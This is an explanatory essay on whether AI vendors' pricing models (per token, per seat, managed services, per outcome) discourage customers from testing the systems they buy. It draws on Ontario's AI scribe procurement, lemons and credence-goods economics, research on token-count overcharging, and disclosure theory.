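# Do AI vendors' business models discourage customers from evaluating the systems they buy?

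## How AI systems are sold and what it means to evaluate one

Most organisations that use AI buy it from a vendor, which may have trained the underlying model itself or built a product on a model it rents from another company. Some customers pay by the amount of text the model processes, others by the employee, by the year or by the finished piece of work. These terms affect what a vendor stands to gain or lose when a customer tests the product carefully. Whether they lead customers to test less than they otherwise would is an open question. The answer matters because customers often know little about how well a system works on their own tasks.

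### A purchase in Ontario

In April 2025 the Canadian province of Ontario opened a list of approved vendors of AI scribes, systems that record a conversation between a doctor and a patient and write the medical note. Supply Ontario, the province's procurement agency, had chosen the 20 vendors through a competition. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) describes how they qualified.

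Vendors first declared that their systems met the requirements. Supply Ontario then scored each vendor out of 530 points, and a vendor needed 371 to pass. A presence in Ontario was worth up to 159 points, while the accuracy of the medical notes was worth up to 20, or 4% of the total. No criterion had its own minimum score, so a vendor with zero for accuracy, system security and bias controls could still have scored 437 points and passed.

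To test accuracy, Supply Ontario sent every vendor the same two simulated recordings. The vendors ran them offline, sent back the notes and signed a statement that they had not edited the notes. Medical professionals found errors in the notes of all 20 approved vendors. Twelve systems recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed. Nine made things up, including a statement that the doctor had found no masses, and 17 missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two tests.

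A clinic that signed with one of these vendors could know the price, the vendor's promises and that the vendor had passed. Neither the clinic nor Supply Ontario could know how often the scribe would get a drug wrong in that clinic's consulting rooms, with its patients and their accents, because two recordings are far too few to show this. A scribe that makes errors in half of its notes, at random, would still produce two clean notes a quarter of the time. If its vendor ran each recording five times and sent in the best attempt, the chance would rise to about 94%. The Auditor General raised the risk of repeated runs but did not find that any vendor had made them. All 20 sets of notes contained errors, which suggests that few vendors did this, or that it didn't help.

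Supply Ontario relied on vendors' promises about security to a similar degree. Eleven of the 20 vendors filed no third-party audit report or security certificate, and Supply Ontario accepted their declarations that they kept the necessary documents. In Healthy Debate's *If AI scribes were the test run* (2026), doctors who use scribes argued that this reliance on unverified statements was a more important finding than the invented content that made the headlines. The C.D. Howe Institute (2026), a Canadian think tank, noted that the test results apply to tools in use through summer 2025 and called for regular evaluation because the tools change so quickly.

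### What customers pay for and what they hold

The most basic way to buy AI is by the token, a piece of text that is often only part of a word. The customer's software sends text to a model on the vendor's servers through an application programming interface (API), and the vendor counts the tokens going in and coming out. Anthropic charges $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for Claude Fable 5.2, its most capable generally available model for technical work, according to its product page *Claude Fable 5.2*. At those rates, a customer pays $36 to try the model on 1,000 of its own documents if each is 2,000 tokens long and needs a 500-token answer. Paying someone competent to mark the answers will usually cost far more.

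In return, the customer mostly gets the outputs and the job of judging them. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, the customer owns the outputs and must evaluate whether they suit its use. Anthropic provides the service "as is", can change its published prices on 30 days' notice and in most cases limits its liability to the past 12 months' fees. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, has a similar disclaimer, liability cap and notice period for price rises, though it promises 12 months' notice before it withdraws a material function.

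Seat subscriptions work more like ordinary office software, with the customer paying a fixed fee for each user. Microsoft sells Microsoft 365 Copilot Business, its AI assistant for smaller firms, at $18 per user per month under an offer that runs to the end of 2026. The customer gets a finished product and can watch how its staff use it, but running several thousand test cases through a chat window is more awkward than sending them through an API.

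During 2026 vendors moved a good deal of the seat business onto meters:

- GitHub (2026), Microsoft's platform for software developers, kept the price of Copilot Business at $19 per user per month. Since 1 June, though, the fee has included $19 of credits that run down with token use. GitHub's stated reason was that a quick question and a coding session of several hours could cost a user the same, while GitHub absorbed much of the difference.
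- Anthropic went further with its Enterprise plan. The seat fee now includes no usage at all, and the customer pays API rates for every token.
- OpenAI replaced its charges per message with charges per token on its token-based ChatGPT Enterprise agreements.
- Microsoft chose 1 December as the date from which new Copilot Business licences sold through its partner programme would arrive with usage billing switched on, as described in Frontier's *Microsoft Makes Metered AI Default-On for Copilot Business CSP Sales* (2026).
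- Atlassian, which makes the project tracker Jira, set 3 December for the start of billing on most of its new meters. Nordqvist (2026), in *AI agents are changing how businesses pay for software*, reported that one of them counts some customer requests that an AI agent resolves without passing them to a person.

In a managed service, the vendor configures, runs and monitors the system for the customer. City phone assistants come close to this. Richmond, Virginia, signed a $46,000 contract in January 2025 with the contractor CDW Government to build a call assistant that runs on Amazon's call-centre software, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. The city pays separately for usage, which it expected to cost $24,000 a year, but it has spent roughly $6,600 since the system went live in April 2025. Newport's city council considered a bundle for $33,600 a year after a 30% discount. Before the discount,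 an AI search tool and an AI phone line accounted for only $12,000 of the price, and software for customer records and workflows accounted for the other $36,000. What's Up Newp, a local news site, described a six-month trial for $14,000 with a right to a full refund in the first 30 days, which would at least let the city recover its money if the system tested badly in that month.

A customer in this position may have little more than a working service and some figures about it, which may not measure how well it works. Riverside, California, spends about $50,000 a year on an assistant for its non-emergency line. When someone asked how accurate it was, the figure cited was that about 75% of its calls had stayed with the assistant, according to TechSpot's *A California city built a $50,000 AI for its 311 line* (2026). That figure would include any callers who accepted a wrong answer and hung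 up. Bill Maurer (2026), a dean at UC Irvine, which is leading a project to develop tests for such systems, described city oversight as "focused on basic operational metrics" and not on whether the systems help residents.

Vendors usually sell support contracts, which cover help from their staff, in addition to one of these arrangements. AWS's online marketplace lists three Premier support tiers for Zendesk, a company that makes customer-service software. They cost 15%, 20% or 25% of the customer's annual spending on Zendesk, with minimums of $5,100, $30,000 and $90,000 respectively. A customer that spends $400,000 a year would pay $100,000 for the top tier. The price depends on how much the customer spends, regardless of how much trouble it has with the system.

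Under outcome-based pricing, customers pay for each result that counts as achieved. The same AWS listing puts Zendesk's price at $1.50 per automated resolution, meaning a customer request that the AI settles. TechRadar's *Stop thinking of agents as software* reports that Zendesk made this the centre of its pricing in 2026, when it announced that customers would pay only for interactions its AI had successfully resolved. Deciding what counts as a resolution is hard. According to a comparison by CX Foundation (2026), Salesforce, which sells software for managing customers, lists $2.00 for each case in which the person confirms that the problem is solved, while Zendesk counts a case as resolved if the person does not get in touch again within 72 hours.

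For some automatic replies, Zendesk counts a resolution when neither the person nor a human agent has written back within 72 hours, a rule that doesn't distinguish someone who gave up from someone whose problem went away. Zendesk says in its marketing that rule-based checks and an AI assessment of the whole conversation must confirm each resolution, and that it does not charge for abandoned chats. Those are real safeguards, but Zendesk both runs them and bills for the resolutions. The Pricing Conundrum's *Outcome-based Pricing in Practice* argues more generally that naming an outcome is far easier than finding evidence of it that both sides accept.

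Vendors can sell the same product under several pricing models. Salesforce sells a single agent product by credits, conversations, users and resolutions (Frontier, *Salesforce and monday.com Shift AI Agent Pricing Beyond Seats*, 2026). Buyers also differ in how they prefer to pay. In a survey from the first half of 2026 by the analyst firm Futurum, 43% of buyers preferred to pay for consumption and 27% preferred to pay for outcomes (cited in Kirkpatrick, *Are Outcome-Based and Hybrid AI Pricing Models Rewriting the Vendor Playbook?*, 2026).

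### Benchmarking, auditing and switching

Evaluation is any systematic check of how well or how safely a system performs for a stated purpose. The purpose matters because an AI scribe that does well on a clear recording of two speakers may do badly in a noisy ward. Customers can evaluate a system in more than one way, and what they need from the vendor depends heavily on the method.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare systems. Supply Ontario's two recordings were a very small benchmark. A customer can build one without any help from the vendor beyond ordinary use of the product, as long as it can give the system its own tasks, read the outputs, and has someone able to mark them.

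From a system's outputs alone, a customer can at best guess whether the vendor changed the model last month, where the data went, or what happened in conversations that none of its staff reviewed. Answering these questions requires an audit, an examination that uses information or access held by the vendor. A customer that doubts its bill for resolved conversations needs the conversation logs and a record of how the vendor's AI classified each one. A customer that sees quality drop needs version records. Questions about bias or security tend to require documents, and often someone on the vendor's staff who can explain them.

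Having the documents is not enough if nobody reads them critically. Ontario also bought a facial recognition system that checks people's identity, and its vendor supplied test reports. The Auditor General found that the test sample was too small and did not represent the province's population. The responsible ministry had not addressed these problems. For the scribes, evaluators checked whether security reports arrived on time and noted any exceptions, but not whether the reports covered risks specific to AI.

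A customer deciding whether to move its work to another vendor needs outputs from both systems on the same tasks. If it switches, it also needs documentation of everything it has built around the old system, such as instructions, workflows and connections to its data, and staff with the time to rebuild them.

Customers are in a position economists call information asymmetry, in which the seller knows more about quality than the buyer does. The scribe vendors could run their systems on as many recordings as they liked, while Supply Ontario saw two notes from each vendor.

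A switching cost is what a customer must spend or lose to move to another vendor. It includes money, retraining, interrupted work and the risk that the replacement is worse.

Lock-in occurs when switching vendors is so difficult or expensive that a customer stays with one it would otherwise leave. CIO Dive reported that in an IBM survey of 1,000 senior executives, more than seven in ten expected switching from their main AI provider to be difficult. The survey measured expectations rather than actual lock-in, and IBM has an interest in the subject because it sells AI services.

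### The question

A revenue model discourages evaluation if it makes a customer test less than they would if the vendor were paid some other way, because tests are harder to run or their results are harder to act on. The customer, system and task must be the same in both cases. Poor testing alone doesn't show that the revenue model discourages evaluation, because the customer might have tested just as little under any other arrangement.

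This makes cases like Ontario's weaker evidence than they look. Supply Ontario chose to give accuracy 4% of the score, and the vendors supplied declarations because the competition called for them. The case shows that a customer bought without knowing much, but not that the vendors' business models were the reason.

There are three main answers. The first is that vendors gain when customers don't test, because a customer that cannot tell a good system from a mediocre one will keep paying for either. The second is that vendors gain from testing, because a cautious customer buys more once it has seen proof that the system works. The third is that the obstacle lies with customers, who may lack the staff, test material or desire to evaluate systems, and would test little under any pricing model.

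## The case that vendors gain when customers do not evaluate

Customers pay for what they believe a system will do, so a vendor whose system does less has reason to hope nobody checks. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Life Gives You AI* that AI providers are "incentivized to reveal favorable but hide unfavorable information", which limits what voluntary openness can achieve. Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) make a narrower claim about bills for large language models (LLMs) in *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?*, writing that customers who pay by the token "cannot prove, or even know, whether a provider is overcharging them". Both papers build on older economic research about sellers who know more than their buyers, and that research provides most of the support for the argument.

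### A market for lemons

The economist George Akerlof's 1970 model of the second-hand car market also applies to AI. Suppose half of the AI systems on sale are worth 100 to a buyer and cost the vendor 50 to supply, while the other half are worth 20 and cost 10. Each vendor knows which kind it sells. Buyers know only that half the systems are of each kind, so they will pay at most the average value, 60, for an untested system. If they test, they pay what the system is worth.

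| | Vendor of the good system | Vendor of the weak system |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers do not test (one price, 60) | earns 10 | earns 50 |
| Buyers test (prices 100 and 20) | earns 50 | earns 10 |

Testing lowers the weak vendor's earnings by 40 and raises the good vendor's by 40, so their combined earnings are 60 either way. The claim that vendors gain from untested sales therefore applies only to weak vendors, unless there is some reason a good one would gain too.

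Now suppose the good system costs 70 to supply. It is still worth making, since buyers value it at 100, but at a price of 60 its vendor loses 10 on every sale and leaves the market. Buyers realize that only weak systems remain and will pay no more than 20. The weak vendor then earns 10 a sale, the same as if everybody tested, and the good vendor loses the 30 a sale it could have earned if buyers tested. The weak vendor therefore profits from opacity only while better vendors stay and hold up the price. Erlei and colleagues describe the general process, which economists call a death spiral. As the share of lemons grows, buyers offer less, which drives out more good sellers and raises the share of lemons further.

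In Ontario's competition for AI scribes, accuracy counted for so little of the score that a careless vendor could expect nearly the same reward as an accurate one.

### An experiment with 330 buyers

Buyers in Akerlof's model know the average quality on offer and act on it. Erlei and colleagues tested whether real people do the same by putting 330 online participants in a small simulated market for AI. Each participant made 30 decisions, ten on each of three tasks: judging whether a skin lesion in a picture was malignant, whether to approve a loan, and whether a hotel review was fake. They could make each decision alone or hand it to one of ten simulated AI systems. A right answer earned 30 coins, about ten US cents. The good systems were right 90% of the time and the lemons 15%. The researchers assumed from earlier studies that people working alone would be right about 55% of the time.

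The researchers varied how many of the ten systems were lemons (three, six or nine) and did not tell participants the number. Some participants saw only the systems' names, while others saw an accuracy score for each system. A low score always meant a lemon, but a third of the lemons scored as high as the good systems, much as a real product can do well on a public benchmark and badly on a customer's own data. Each of these six combinations had 50 participants. Another 30 participants faced nine lemons but saw enough information to identify the good system every time.

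Participants who saw only names picked lemons about as often as chance would predict. Although they received feedback after every decision, their estimates of the number of lemons barely improved. They overestimated the number when three of the ten systems were lemons and underestimated it when six or nine were. Across the groups that saw names or accuracy scores, participants handed the AI about 60% of decisions when three systems were lemons, 48% when six were, and 33% when nine were. With nine lemons, a participant without full information would have earned more on average by never using the AI.

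Showing participants the accuracy score did not significantly change how often they used the AI, but it did change which systems they used. With three lemons in the pool, participants who saw the score earned 36 more coins per ten decisions than those who did not, equivalent to a little over one extra right answer. With six lemons, they earned 24 more. In theory, people who pick blindly from a pool with six lemons earn 3 fewer coins per decision than they would working alone, while people who pick from the high scorers earn 3 more. With nine lemons, the score added only 8 coins per ten decisions, a difference that could easily be chance, while full information added 91.

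Much as in the worked case, partial disclosure left the total amount of business roughly unchanged and moved it from weak systems to good ones. Good vendors may still gain less from proving their quality than the model predicts. Even participants who could identify the 90% system every time used it for only 57.7% of their decisions, which cost them about a fifth of their potential earnings.

The design leaves out much of what matters in a sale between companies. The researchers fixed the prices and simulated the sellers, so the results cannot show whether vendors would hide anything. They also drew a new pool of systems every round, so nobody could find a good one and stay with it. The lemons were right only 15% of the time on yes-or-no questions, so anyone who noticed could do the opposite of what they recommended. Real weak systems are usually closer to good ones and harder to tell apart,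 which probably makes learning from use harder than it was here.

### When use does not reveal quality

Economists sort goods by when the buyer learns their quality. In *The Economics of Credence Goods*, Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter give clothes as an example of goods a buyer can inspect before paying, and wine as an example of goods a buyer must try first. With credence goods, such as car repairs and much medical treatment, the buyer may never learn the quality. In *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006) attribute this difficulty to the customer not knowing what he needs. If his car runs again, he cannot tell whether it needed the new engine he paid for or only an adjustment.

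They distinguish three ways in which a seller can exploit this, and each has a counterpart in AI:

- Undertreatment means supplying too little, such as a cheap model that fails on the customer's harder cases.
- Overtreatment means supplying more than the job needs, such as an expensive model for routine sorting of emails that a small one would handle as well.
- Overcharging means billing for work the seller did not do.

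The kind of fraud a customer should worry about depends on what the customer can check. Dulleck and Kerschbamer imagine a garage customer who pays only if the car runs but cannot see the repair. A dishonest mechanic would do the cheap repair and bill for the expensive one. If the customer asks to keep the replaced parts, the mechanic can no longer do this, but he can still replace parts that were fine. Checking only part of the work may therefore just push a dishonest seller towards a different kind of fraud.

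Sellers in other trades do behave this way. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer (2020), in *Credence goods in the literature*, review a Swiss study in which one patient who needed no treatment visited 180 dentists, and 50 of them recommended some. In another study, more than half of the repairs mechanics made during undercover visits were unnecessary. Researchers who took computers to Austrian repair shops found mostly inflated working hours and some needlessly replaced parts. Among taxi drivers, about 45% took at least a short detour and 11% asked for more than the correct fare. These studies are not evidence about AI vendors, but they do show that ordinary professionals with customers to lose will often overcharge or do unnecessary work when the customer can't tell.

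AI is more of a credence good for some tasks than for others. A programmer can run the code an AI wrote, and a doctor who remembers the consultation can correct the AI's note. But a company whose AI agent handled 40,000 customer requests last month cannot easily judge how many a person, or a model at a tenth of the price, would have handled better. To find out, it would have to run the alternative on the same requests and grade the answers, an evaluation that many customers skip.

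### Vendors that diagnose, build and report

The idea fits managed services best, because there the vendor decides what the customer needs, supplies it, and often reports on how well it worked. During 2026 the largest AI developers moved into this business. In May Anthropic and three investment firms, Blackstone, Hellman & Friedman and Goldman Sachs, announced a company that would find uses for Anthropic's Claude models inside mid-sized businesses, build the systems and support them over the long term. Anthropic's *Building a new enterprise AI services company* (2026) names community banks, manufacturers and regional health systems as examples of customers that lack the staff to do this alone. GIC (2026), a Singaporean state investor backing the company, says the company's task is to "design, build, and maintain" AI deployments. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic takes shot at consulting industry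 in joint venture*, noted that this puts Anthropic in direct competition with the largest consulting firms. According to Hellman & Friedman (2026), the company began doing business in July as Ode with Anthropic.

OpenAI announced its own version a week after Anthropic, with more than $4 billion of initial investment. In a typical engagement, according to OpenAI (2026), engineers from the OpenAI Deployment Company, which OpenAI controls, first identify where AI could create the most value. They then choose a few workflows with the customer's managers and "design, build, test, and deploy" systems that connect OpenAI's models to the customer's data and tools. Buying Tomoro, a consulting firm, was to bring in about 150 engineers and specialists. Axios' *OpenAI deployment arm to acquire Northslope* (2026) reported in July that buying Northslope as well would take the number of engineers into the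 hundreds. On its Enterprise Frontier Program page, OpenAI also offers to have its engineers help customers "operationalize governance". The vendor's engineers would then be working on the customer's rules for the vendor's product. Liang's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google turn to deployment engineers* (2026) reported that Google was recruiting similar engineers by June.

A diagnostic run by OpenAI's engineers is unlikely to end with advice to buy from Google or to leave the work to people. OpenAI owns most of the Deployment Company, so it stands to earn from both the engineers' work and the tokens that the finished system uses. Premier support for Zendesk creates a milder version of the same conflict. Its price rises with the customer's spending on Zendesk, so if the support staff advise a customer to buy more, their employer earns from both the purchase and the higher support fee.

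Dulleck and Kerschbamer point out that separating doctors from pharmacies removes the profit from overprescribing. The equivalent for AI would be a consultancy that diagnoses customers' needs and tests systems but sells no models. Several of the firms best placed to do this now have commercial ties to model vendors. Bain & Company, Capgemini and McKinsey are investors in the OpenAI Deployment Company, while Accenture, Deloitte and PwC belong to Anthropic's partner network. IBM's consulting arm is to work with engineers trained by OpenAI, according to Greiner's *IBM consultants will deploy OpenAI services* (2026). These ties don't prevent a consultant from giving honest advice, but they leave customers with fewer sources of a disinterested second opinion.

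The deployment businesses also supply the best evidence against a cynical reading of vendors' motives. The Spanish bank BBVA had worked for months on a tool for analysing credit risk before an OpenAI engineer helped rebuild it. The tool's accuracy rose from under 60% to 80%, partly because the new design included AI agents that only checked other agents' work, according to Zhao Ying's *全力推动企业部署AI！*, a Chinese summary of a Wall Street Journal report. BBVA is a founding partner of the Deployment Company, so it is not an independent source, and an accuracy figure means little without knowing who chose the cases and marked the answers. Still, the engineer helped build in more checking than the bank had managed alone, which a vendor trying to keep its customer ignorant would be unlikely to do.

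Dulleck and Kerschbamer show that competition can keep expert sellers honest if three conditions hold. First, customers are alike in what they need and what a solution is worth to them. Second, once the expert has made a diagnosis, the customer and expert are in effect committed to going ahead together. Third, either the customer can verify which service it received, or the seller is liable for supplying one that is too weak.

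Sellers then settle on prices that remove the temptation. If customers can verify the service, for instance, a seller makes the same profit on the cheap repair as on the expensive one, and has no reason to favor either.

AI vendors' prices do not generally work like this. Suppose a vendor charges $4 per million tokens for a small model and $40 for a large one, and half of each price is profit. It earns $2 per million tokens from the small model and $20 from the large one, so it earns more when a customer buys the large model without needing it. The other conditions also look doubtful. A community bank and a hospital group are very different customers, and vendors such as Anthropic cap their liability. The commitment condition may well hold, since a customer that has had a vendor's engineers working inside the company for months is unlikely to start again with another vendor.

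### Billing by the token

Artola Velasco and colleagues analyzed one form of overcharging mathematically. It is possible because the same text can be split into tokens in several ways. For example, a customer asks for the oldest city in the world, and the model writes "Damascus" as two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus". The provider, the company that runs the model, can report and bill for four tokens, "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus", while the customer still receives the word "Damascus".

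Under a fixed price per token, the provider's profit on an answer is

profit = price × tokens reported − cost × tokens generated − cost of misreporting.

The provider's cost depends on what the model actually did, so any extra tokens the provider reports bring in revenue at no added cost. The customer values the text, which is the same whether or not the bill is honest, so even careful testing of the answers wouldn't reveal the overcharge. The customer would need a record of how the model produced the text, and only the provider has that.

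One remedy would be to make providers publish the probability the model gave to each token. Providers commonly limit a model's choice of next token to the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to some threshold, such as 95%. A split containing a token outside that set could not have come from the model, so the customer could contest it. Artola Velasco and colleagues prove that finding the longest split that would pass this check is NP-hard, which means there is no known efficient method that always works.

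A dishonest provider needs only a longer split, though, not the longest one. The researchers wrote a simple procedure that picks a token with a high number in the model's vocabulary (these tend to be long), cuts it in two, and repeats this a set number of times. It then checks once whether the result is plausible. If so, the provider reports the longer version; if not, it reports the true one. In tests on answers to 600 real user prompts, a provider using Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model whose weights are public, could overcharge by up to 11.2% when the threshold was 99%, by 1.8% at 95% and by 0.28% at 90%. The extra revenue more than paid for the computing needed to run the check.

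These gains came at settings that make a model's output unusually random, which providers use more for creative writing than for business tasks. The trick is therefore less of a risk to a customer who uses conservative settings and whose provider publishes its probabilities. A provider that doesn't publish them can split the output as finely as it likes, down to single letters. The experiments show that a provider could do this, but they are not evidence that any provider does.

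The proposed fix is to charge by the character. To remove the incentive, a text must have the same price however the provider splits it into tokens. The provider could split it into single characters, since each character is itself a token. So if a text's price is the sum of its token prices, it must also equal the sum of its character prices. The simplest such rule is to charge the same for every character.

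A provider that switched to charging by the character could keep its average profit margin by multiplying its price per token by its average number of tokens per character. At $40 per million output tokens and four characters per token, the price would be $10 per million characters. In the researchers' tests, 92% to 94% of answers stayed profitable under per-character pricing. The ones that lost money had few characters per token, as answers in languages other than English often do. Under either pricing rule, however, a vendor gains when its model writes more than necessary.

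One objection is that no serious company would risk its reputation for a few per cent. Artola Velasco and colleagues reply that companies with a great deal to lose have cheated where buyers could not check, citing car makers that falsified emissions data. They add that a growing number of small providers, with less reputation at stake, now serve AI models. This is a fair answer for the small providers, but for the largest vendors it shows only that cheating is possible, and a single engineer who revealed it could do them serious damage.

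### What the argument depends on

The lemons model assumes that some vendors are weak and that customers do not learn from use. Suppose buyers in the worked case paid 60 every month and recognised a weak system after the first month. The weak vendor would earn 50 and lose the customer. The good vendor would earn 10 a month and overtake it in the sixth month, even if its price never rose. A subscription that customers can cancel therefore weakens the argument considerably, unless they are locked in. Erlei and colleagues derive the death spiral for a competitive market that any seller can enter, so the model does not require weak competition. Competition helps only if good vendors can prove that they are good.

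A vendor with a decent product can also gain when customers don't test it, if the product suits some customers and not others. Suppose a system costs 10 to supply, sells at one list price, and is worth 100 to half of its customers and 20 to the rest. If nobody tests it, everyone pays 60, the average value, and the vendor earns 100 from each pair of customers. If everyone tests it, the vendor does best by charging 100 and selling only to the half it suits, which earns 90 from each pair.

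The result reverses if the system costs more than 20 to supply. The vendor then spends more on serving unsuited customers than the system is worth to them, so the vendor does better when testing sends them away. Vendors therefore have more reason to be opaque about software that costs almost nothing to run than about AI whose heavy users are expensive to serve.

The arguments about credence goods and token billing apply even when the product is good and customers buy repeatedly. A vendor with the best model can still recommend it for jobs that don't need it, and a customer can renew for years without noticing. Competition may even make vendors more tempted to overreport tokens. If an honest provider charges $10 per million tokens, a dishonest rival can advertise $8 and report 125 tokens for every 100 it generates. Customers pay the same for the same text, but the rival looks 20% cheaper and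 takes the business.

A vendor can also profit from a customer's ignorance without causing it. The weak vendor in the worked case earns its 50 whether it hid its test results or the customer never asked for any. The incentive alone therefore does not show that business models discourage evaluation. Showing that would also take either evidence of what vendors do to make testing harder or a reason why customers would test more if they paid in another way.

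The worked case does supply a reason of the second kind. Under a flat fee, the weak vendor collects 60, the same as the good one, until someone tests. Suppose instead that customers pay 1 for each request the system settles, and that the good system settles 100 requests and the weak one 20. The good vendor then earns 50 and the weak one 10, the same as if every customer had tested. Payment by result can therefore replace a test, provided the count is accurate. But the customer still has to check the count. When the vendor's own software decides which requests count as settled, as Zendesk's does, a vendor that can no longer profit from a weak system can profit from counting generously instead.

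## The case that vendors gain when customers do evaluate

A vendor with a good system loses money when buyers cannot tell it from a bad one. In the lemons example, the good vendor earned 10 on an untested sale and 50 on a tested one, so it had good reason to want a test. In 1981 two economists showed that the pressure to prove quality can spread from the best vendor to all the others if proof is cheap and buyers are suspicious enough.

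### How silence gives a weak vendor away

Suppose three vendors sell systems worth 100, 60 and 20. Buyers cannot tell them apart, so they will pay the average, 60, for any of them. If vendors can prove their quality at no cost, the vendor of the best system does so, because its price rises from 60 to 100. Buyers then know that an unproven system is worth 60 or 20, and they cut their offer to 40. The middle vendor now gains from proving its quality too. Only the worst vendor stays silent, and buyers pay it 20, the same as if it had published its results. Economists call this process unravelling.

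*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) shows that this process does not need competing sellers, using the example of a single seller of boxed apples. Buyers know that a box holds at most 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. The seller may be vague but cannot lie. If the label promises at least six apples, buyers should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven. If there is no label, they should assume that the box is empty. The seller can foresee this, so he writes the true number. Grossman also assumed that the buyer and seller would never deal with each other again, so the result does not depend on reputation or the hope of a renewal.

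Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who can conceal any of the data about his product but cannot falsify it. The buyer assumes that any missing data is unfavorable, so the salesman gains nothing by concealing it. On this reasoning, a customer would take an AI vendor's refusal of a trial as a sign that its system is weak.

### Where AI markets fall short of the model

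The result changes if proof costs too much or if buyers infer nothing from a vendor's silence. If proof costs 25, the best vendor still pays for it, because proof raises its price by 40. Proof would raise the middle vendor's price by only 20, so the middle vendor stays silent and sells at 40, as does the worst vendor. If proof is free but buyers still pay 60 for anything unproven, the worst vendor collects 60. The table shows what each vendor keeps per sale after paying for any proof.

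| | System worth 100 | System worth 60 | System worth 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No vendor can prove its quality | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Proof is free and buyers distrust silence | 100 | 60 | 20 |
| Proof costs 25 and buyers distrust silence | 75 | 40 | 40 |
| Proof is free and buyers ignore silence | 100 | 60 | 60 |

Proving that an AI system works for a customer is often expensive because the vendor does not already have the evidence. Grossman's buyers can learn something from a seller's silence because they know the seller has counted the apples. An AI vendor has usually never seen the customer's documents, so the customer can learn nothing from its silence about how well its system handles them. Someone has to test the system on that customer's material and mark the answers, and the results may be of little use to the next customer.

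Claims also have to be specific enough to check. Grossman gives the example of a doctor who calls himself the best ulcer doctor in the world, which is too vague. A benchmark score is much more specific, but it raises a problem that Milgrom analyzed in a second version of his model, where the buyer can absorb only some of the salesman's data and the salesman shows the most favorable pieces. Suppose a vendor runs 20 benchmarks, scores 42, 44, 46 and so on up to 80, and publishes its top five. The published average is 76 and the true average is 61. A buyer who knows that there were 20 can infer that the other 15 scores are no higher than 72, the lowest one published. A buyer who thinks there were only five will take 76 as the true average. Milgrom's result assumes that buyers know how much data exists, but AI customers generally don't know how many tests a vendor ran.

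Real buyers also seem to be less suspicious than the theory requires. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports an experiment in which one player held private information and could reveal it to another. The informed players disclosed good news and withheld bad news. How much they withheld depended on how they expected the uninformed players to react, and on average they guessed right. Many of the uninformed players were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. A company that chooses an AI vendor every few years gets very little such feedback.

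AI developers' publications fit this pattern of partial disclosure. According to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), companies gain from publishing capability results because they help sales, while reporting risks could expose them to lawsuits. Only four of the 13 companies it covers (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested for risks before release and reported the results on release. If customers treated silence as Grossman's buyers do, the other nine would be under heavy pressure to do the same. The legal risk also makes silence harder to interpret, since a silent company may have bad results or may only be avoiding lawsuits.

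Erlei and colleagues cite research that found a similar split in voluntary nutrition labeling, where makers of good products disclosed and makers of bad ones often did not. Voluntary disclosure can therefore help a customer find a strong vendor without exposing the weak ones.

### Metered revenue and the pilot that never grows

A vendor's pricing can give it a reason to want customers to test, even where unravelling fails. The trial on 1,000 documents cost $36 at Anthropic's prices, so a customer that went on to process a million such documents a month would pay $36,000 a month. If a careful trial raised the chance of that from 20% to 40%, it would add $7,200 a month to the vendor's expected revenue, 200 times what the vendor charged for the trial. A vendor that bills by the token also loses revenue as soon as a customer stops trusting the system and uses it less. Under a flat seat fee, by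 contrast, a customer that bought 500 seats and barely used them would pay as much as one that relied on them every day, at least until renewal.

Some people who sell to large companies describe trust as the bottleneck. Ian Webster and Michael D'Angelo, who founded Promptfoo, which makes software for testing AI systems, wrote in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* that tests for security, safety and similar risks were "the biggest blockers to shipping AI", especially at large enterprises. They had testing software to sell, but a vendor that bills for usage would also have reason to want those tests finished.

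The incentive can reverse once the customer has moved its work over. Suppose the customer with the $36,000 bill runs a second test and finds that a model at a tenth of the price handles three-quarters of its documents equally well. Moving those documents to the cheaper model would cut its bill to $11,700. Metered vendors therefore have much more to gain from a test before the rollout than after it. The main exception might be when a rival is about to show the customer the cheaper option, since the current vendor then does better to recommend its own small model than to lose the account.

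Evaluation also helps vendors win customers from rivals. A customer knows roughly how its current system performs but not how a new vendor's would, so the new vendor needs a comparison on the customer's own work to win the business. The current vendor would prefer to avoid one. But every large AI vendor is the newcomer at thousands of companies, so a vendor that made testing harder everywhere would also hurt its own sales.

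Vendors that retire old models have a further reason to want customers to keep a set of tests. On its *Deprecations* page, OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it withdraws a generally available model, partly so that customers can evaluate the replacement. On 11 June 2026, it gave developers until 11 December to stop using its older GPT-5 and o3 models, and recommended versions of GPT-5.6. A customer with a good test set can check the new model in days. Without one, the customer has to switch without knowing how well the new model will work, and may decide that if it must start again it might as well look at other vendors. In its documentation, OpenAI calls such tests "an essential component to building reliable applications", especially for customers upgrading or trying new models. The same tests would also let the customer score a competitor's model.

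### Paying for results

Under outcome-based pricing, a vendor has to measure results to calculate the bill. Zendesk, for example, lists a price of $1.50 per automated resolution. Suppose a shop's AI agent receives 10,000 customer requests a month, Zendesk counts 6,000 as resolved, and each request costs Zendesk 30 cents in computing whether or not the agent resolves it. Zendesk bills $9,000, spends $3,000 and keeps $6,000. If it improves the agent so that 7,000 requests count as resolved, it keeps $7,500. To earn the extra $1,500, it has to find out which requests the agent failed on and why. Under a flat fee, the same improvement would earn Zendesk nothing extra until the contract came up for renewal.

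Grossman's paper describes a similar arrangement. Some qualities are too hard to describe or check, such as how well a factory built a car, but anyone can see whether the car breaks down. A warranty against breakdowns can then take the place of proof that the car was built well. Grossman argued that buyers should distrust a seller who offers less than a full warranty, because a seller of good products would lose little by offering one. By the same logic, a customer might wonder about the quality of an AI system if its vendor refuses to charge by result.

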